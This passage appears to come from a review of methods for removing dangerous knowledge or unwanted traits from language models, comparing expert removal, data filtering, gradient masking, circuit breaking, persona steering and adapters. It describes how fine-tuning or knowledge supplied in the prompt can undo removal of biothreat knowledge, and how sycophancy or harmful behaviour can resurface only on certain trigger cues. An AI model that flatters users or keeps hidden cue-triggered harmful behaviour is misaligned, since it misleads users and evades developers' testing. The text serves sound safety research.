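| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
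| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

REX clearly kept more of the removal, but the comparison favours it. Jin and colleagues reattached the dangerous experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. During fine-tuning, the model could send related text to those experts, so deleting them removed much of what it had relearned. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released version doesn't have the experts, so these figures don't predict how much of the removal would survive that person's fine-tuning.

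The Intern-S2 result also suggests that the cleanup is less durable than the deletion. Deleting the experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup lowered it further to 29.6%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 55.0%, possibly because it undid much of the cleanup but not the deletion.

After fine-tuning, the REX models with biology removed scored 2.3 to 4.4 points lower on MMLU than the original models with the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU, although they make up 15% of the questions. REX therefore also removes a good deal of harmless biology.

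### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats that anyone could answer after reading a certain scientific abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in models trained with gradient masking.

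Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to a filtered model, it protected against fine-tuning and supplied text used separately, but no model they tested resisted both together.

How much this matters depends on who uses the model. A person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help, although a model might still explain it or combine it with other sources. A company that runs its own model could even use the weakness to give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and keep everyone else out, without training a second model.

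### Supplying a trait so that training doesn't

The methods so far remove knowledge, but developers also want to fine-tune a model on useful data without it picking up an unwanted trait, such as flattering the user, from the same examples. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering for this in 2025. It adds a direction for the trait, which they call a persona vector, during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

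Adding the unwanted trait during training leaves the model with less of it afterward than ordinary fine-tuning would, because training corrects only the error that remains. Suppose the examples show the trait at a strength of 10 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own contribution to 10. If the vector supplies 6 during training, the model's own contribution has to rise only to 4, and it stays at 4 when the researcher removes the vector. Subtracting 6 during training would strengthen the trait instead, because the model's own contribution would have to rise to 16 to match the examples.

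To suppress the trait in a finished model, the researcher instead subtracts the vector, and has to keep subtracting it for as long as the model runs. Writing the change into the weights avoids this but doesn't make the effect permanent. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that later fine-tuning can weaken the effect while leaving the edit itself almost intact. Across 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed an average of 0.4% of the edit and never more than 2%. Other changes in the weights must have offset the edit, as in the earlier two-weight example.

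Preventative steering doesn't reliably keep a trait away either. Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026). Without steering, this raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained after they trained with the strongest steering they tried and then removed the vector.

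| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, but the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests did. On one benchmark, steering for hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. This may be partly because the hallucination examples had weakened refusal and steering prevented some of that damage. Steering for sycophancy raised the rate from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

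Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues also introduced in 2025, removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the residual stream during both the forward and backward passes of training. Strengthening the concept along those directions then doesn't reduce the training loss, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way. After training, the researcher stops removing the directions. The concept can still return if the model has learned it along directions the researcher missed.

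*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with concept ablation in nine experiments where the training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly harmful. On average, preventative steering gave a better balance between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, but results varied widely between experiments.

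Their own method trains an adapter on the unwanted trait, attaches it while a second adapter learns the task, then discards the first. It works like preventative steering, except that an adapter, rather than a vector, supplies the trait. The simplest version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but retained less of the wanted ones. The results are too uncertain to say how much better the adapters are overall.

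A trait can also seem to be gone but still appear in response to certain prompts. A related method, inoculation prompting, uses an instruction to bring out the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Riché and colleagues found that prompts could bring the trait back if they shared keywords or structure with the instruction, or if they said the opposite. Their simplest adapter left fewer and weaker triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that other common remedies can also leave harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. Developers therefore need to test the model on prompts that resemble the training data as well as on ordinary ones.

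### Durability, selectivity and cost

The methods faced very different tests, so the figures below don't give a ranking.

| Method | Test of durability | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIR | 100 passes through related facts | Most of the removal survived | 1–2 GPU-seconds per fact |
| Distillation with UNDO | 500 steps on the forgotten subject | As slow to relearn as a filtered model at the strongest setting | 60–80% of the computation for retraining |
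| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens on the subject | Still resistant | Pretraining a new model |
| Gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Fine-tuning until it matched an ordinary model | 350 steps, 92 million tokens on the subject | 5–6% more pretraining computation |
| REX | 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the removable experts attached | 41–55% on WMDP biology | Extra training and 2.3–4.4 points on MMLU |
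| Preventative steering | Removing the vector | 28–95% of the trait remained | Unpredictable changes in refusals |

Filtering and gradient masking were about equally durable when Shilov and colleagues compared them under the same conditions. The figures of 305 million tokens for filtering and 92 million for gradient masking don't show that filtering is three times as durable, because they come from different experiments. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of steps, while Shilov and colleagues continued until the model had caught up, and the models differed in size by a factor of 27.

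CIR faced an easier test in one respect, because the fine-tuning data left out the facts used to measure recovery. Nobody has yet fine-tuned a model treated with CIR on hundreds of millions of tokens about the subject itself. Preventative steering had the easiest test, with no further training after the vector was removed, and much of the trait still remained.

CIR is the most selective knowledge-removal method, since it targets individual facts and stops at 0.1% disruption. Filtering and routing work on whole subjects and can also remove harmless knowledge of related ones. Shilov and colleagues reduced this loss by labelling only biology and leaving medicine and chemistry in the training data. Their model retained more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model did, but less knowledge of biology.
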